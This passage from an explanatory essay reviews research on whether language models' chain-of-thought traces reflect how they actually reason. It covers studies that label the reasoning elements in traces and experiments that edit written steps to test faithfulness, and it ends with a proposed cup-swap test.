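The last model in the table is the most informative because it could hardly have scored 97% without an accurate record of who had what. But it could have updated that record with a rule: if x gives y some coins, subtract them from x's total and add them to y's.

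### Sorting traces by what they contain

Researchers can also read chains of thought for signs of a method. In the largest study of this kind, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, drew up a list of 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of valid reasoning | 4 | Logical coherence, compositionality |
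| Monitoring and control | 5 | Self-awareness, choice of strategy |
| Ways of organising knowledge | 7 | Spatial, causal, ordinal |
| Operations | 12 | Reasoning forward from known facts, verification, backtracking |

GPT-4.1 then labelled 192,212 traces from 18 models or datasets. Most came from 16 text models that each attempted 10,597 problems. The 18,000 traces for image problems came from a curated dataset, so they don't show how any one model reasons on its own. For comparison, 236 people thought aloud while solving some of 30 new problems, which produced 1,346 human traces. Fifteen models solved the same problems.

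The models' traces contained nearly every element that the human ones did. On the shared problems, reasoning forward from known facts scored 1.69 out of 2 for models and 1.11 for people, while spatial organisation scored 0.03 for models and 0.05 for people. These scores are weak evidence for rules over layouts. The problems, such as one about a friend who is slow to answer texts, gave little reason to imagine a layout, and someone who adds one object after another to a layout is also reasoning forward from known facts. None of the 28 elements covers listing the possibilities or citing a rule of inference, so the study can't distinguish between mental models and abstract rules.

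The results show that a well-written trace from a language model is weak evidence of correct reasoning. People's correct traces scored 77% higher for logical coherence than their incorrect ones, but the models' correct and incorrect traces scored almost the same, perhaps because language models write consistent text by default. Verification was a better guide to whether a model's trace was correct, as it was 71% lower in incorrect traces than in correct ones.

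Li and colleagues also instructed models to follow the order of elements most typical of successful traces, which usually starts with identifying the problem's relevant features. The five most capable models improved by an average of 9.7 percentage points on problems without a clear procedure or answer. The five weakest got slightly worse overall. So changing how a model writes out its reasoning can change its answers, although the instructions may also have helped by giving advice for that type of problem.

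Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, studied how the statements in a reasoning trace depend on each other. They used logic puzzles played on a grid, so a program could check most statements, and drew an arrow from each premise to what the model concluded from it. Qwen3 235B solved the same puzzle twice, once fairly directly and once after exploring many side paths. So a model may not have a single method, even for one problem. The arrows don't show whether the model reached a conclusion by applying a rule or by looking at the grid it had written down.

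The coding of 1,741 reasoning traces in *Assertion and Belief* (2026) comes closer to distinguishing possibilities from rules. The traces are about sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Some traces include a check of whether both halves of the sentence can be true together, which resembles a search for a possibility. Others rely on a rule. But *Assertion and Belief* treats the traces as more behaviour to explain, rather than as a view of the underlying process.

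That caution is sensible because language models learn much of their style from human text. Textbooks tend to solve seating problems with diagrams and logic problems with lines of proof, and a model may do the same whatever happens in its layers. AI can also write long proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. One example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). But a valid proof doesn't show how the AI found it.

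### Changing what the model wrote

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model produced the answer. To test this, they can change a written step and see whether the answer changes to match.

In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) edited a model's written steps in tasks where those steps determine the answer. In one task, the model wrote down the value of each variable as a short program ran, then gave the program's output. The researchers changed a value if the steps were right, or corrected the steps if they were wrong, and asked for the output again. In another task, the model graded a chemistry answer by filling in a checklist and adding up the points. The table shows how often the final answer matched what was written.

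| Model | Program: own steps | Program: edited steps | Marking: own checklist | Marking: edited checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60% | 47% | 70% | 77% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 66% | 27% | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 74% | 17% | 83% | 83% |

Qwen 3 235B's output usually matched its own steps, but it rarely followed the edited ones. It probably worked out the answer from the program, which was still in the prompt. The models usually followed the edits in the marking task, which was much harder to do directly. Without a checklist, the 12 models in the study averaged only 27% accuracy. So a language model seems to depend more on its written steps when it has no easier way to get the answer.

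A careful person who saw a wrong value in the steps would also go back to the program, so ignoring an edit isn't always a fault. But this can't explain all of the results, because the models tended to follow edits that introduced errors more often than edits that corrected them. The corrections were for problems that the models had got wrong, which may have been harder. Some models also had trouble with the final calculation. When they only had to pass the edited steps to a program that calculated the answer, most of the gap disappeared. Somov and colleagues switched off Qwen 3's reasoning mode, so their results may not hold for models that reason at length.

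An answer might also change merely because the wording changed. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) therefore compares a change to an intermediate value with an edit that keeps the meaning the same and so should not affect the answer. Counting unreadable answers as failures to follow the edit also makes the gap look larger.

When a transformer writes a new token, its early layers can use what its late layers computed for earlier tokens only through the tokens it wrote. This suggests that written steps should matter most when a calculation needs more dependent steps than the layers allow in a single pass, because some intermediate results then have to pass through the text. The model needs that text to finish the calculation, even if the words don't mean what they appear to mean.

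A good test would have the model track five cups through many swaps, writing out the row after each one. Researchers would exchange two cups in one of the written rows and let the model continue. If the later rows followed from the altered one, the model would be relying on its written record. As a check, the researchers could also make an edit that leaves the order unchanged, such as writing "crimson" for "red".

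The model could produce the next row by building a layout of the cups from the words and updating it, or by applying a rule to the words themselves: if x is on the left and y is in the middle, then after the swap y is on the left and x is in the middle. Both methods would produce the same row. To tell them apart, researchers would have to examine the model's activations while it writes that row, and test whether changing one cup's position in those activations also changes its relations to the other four.
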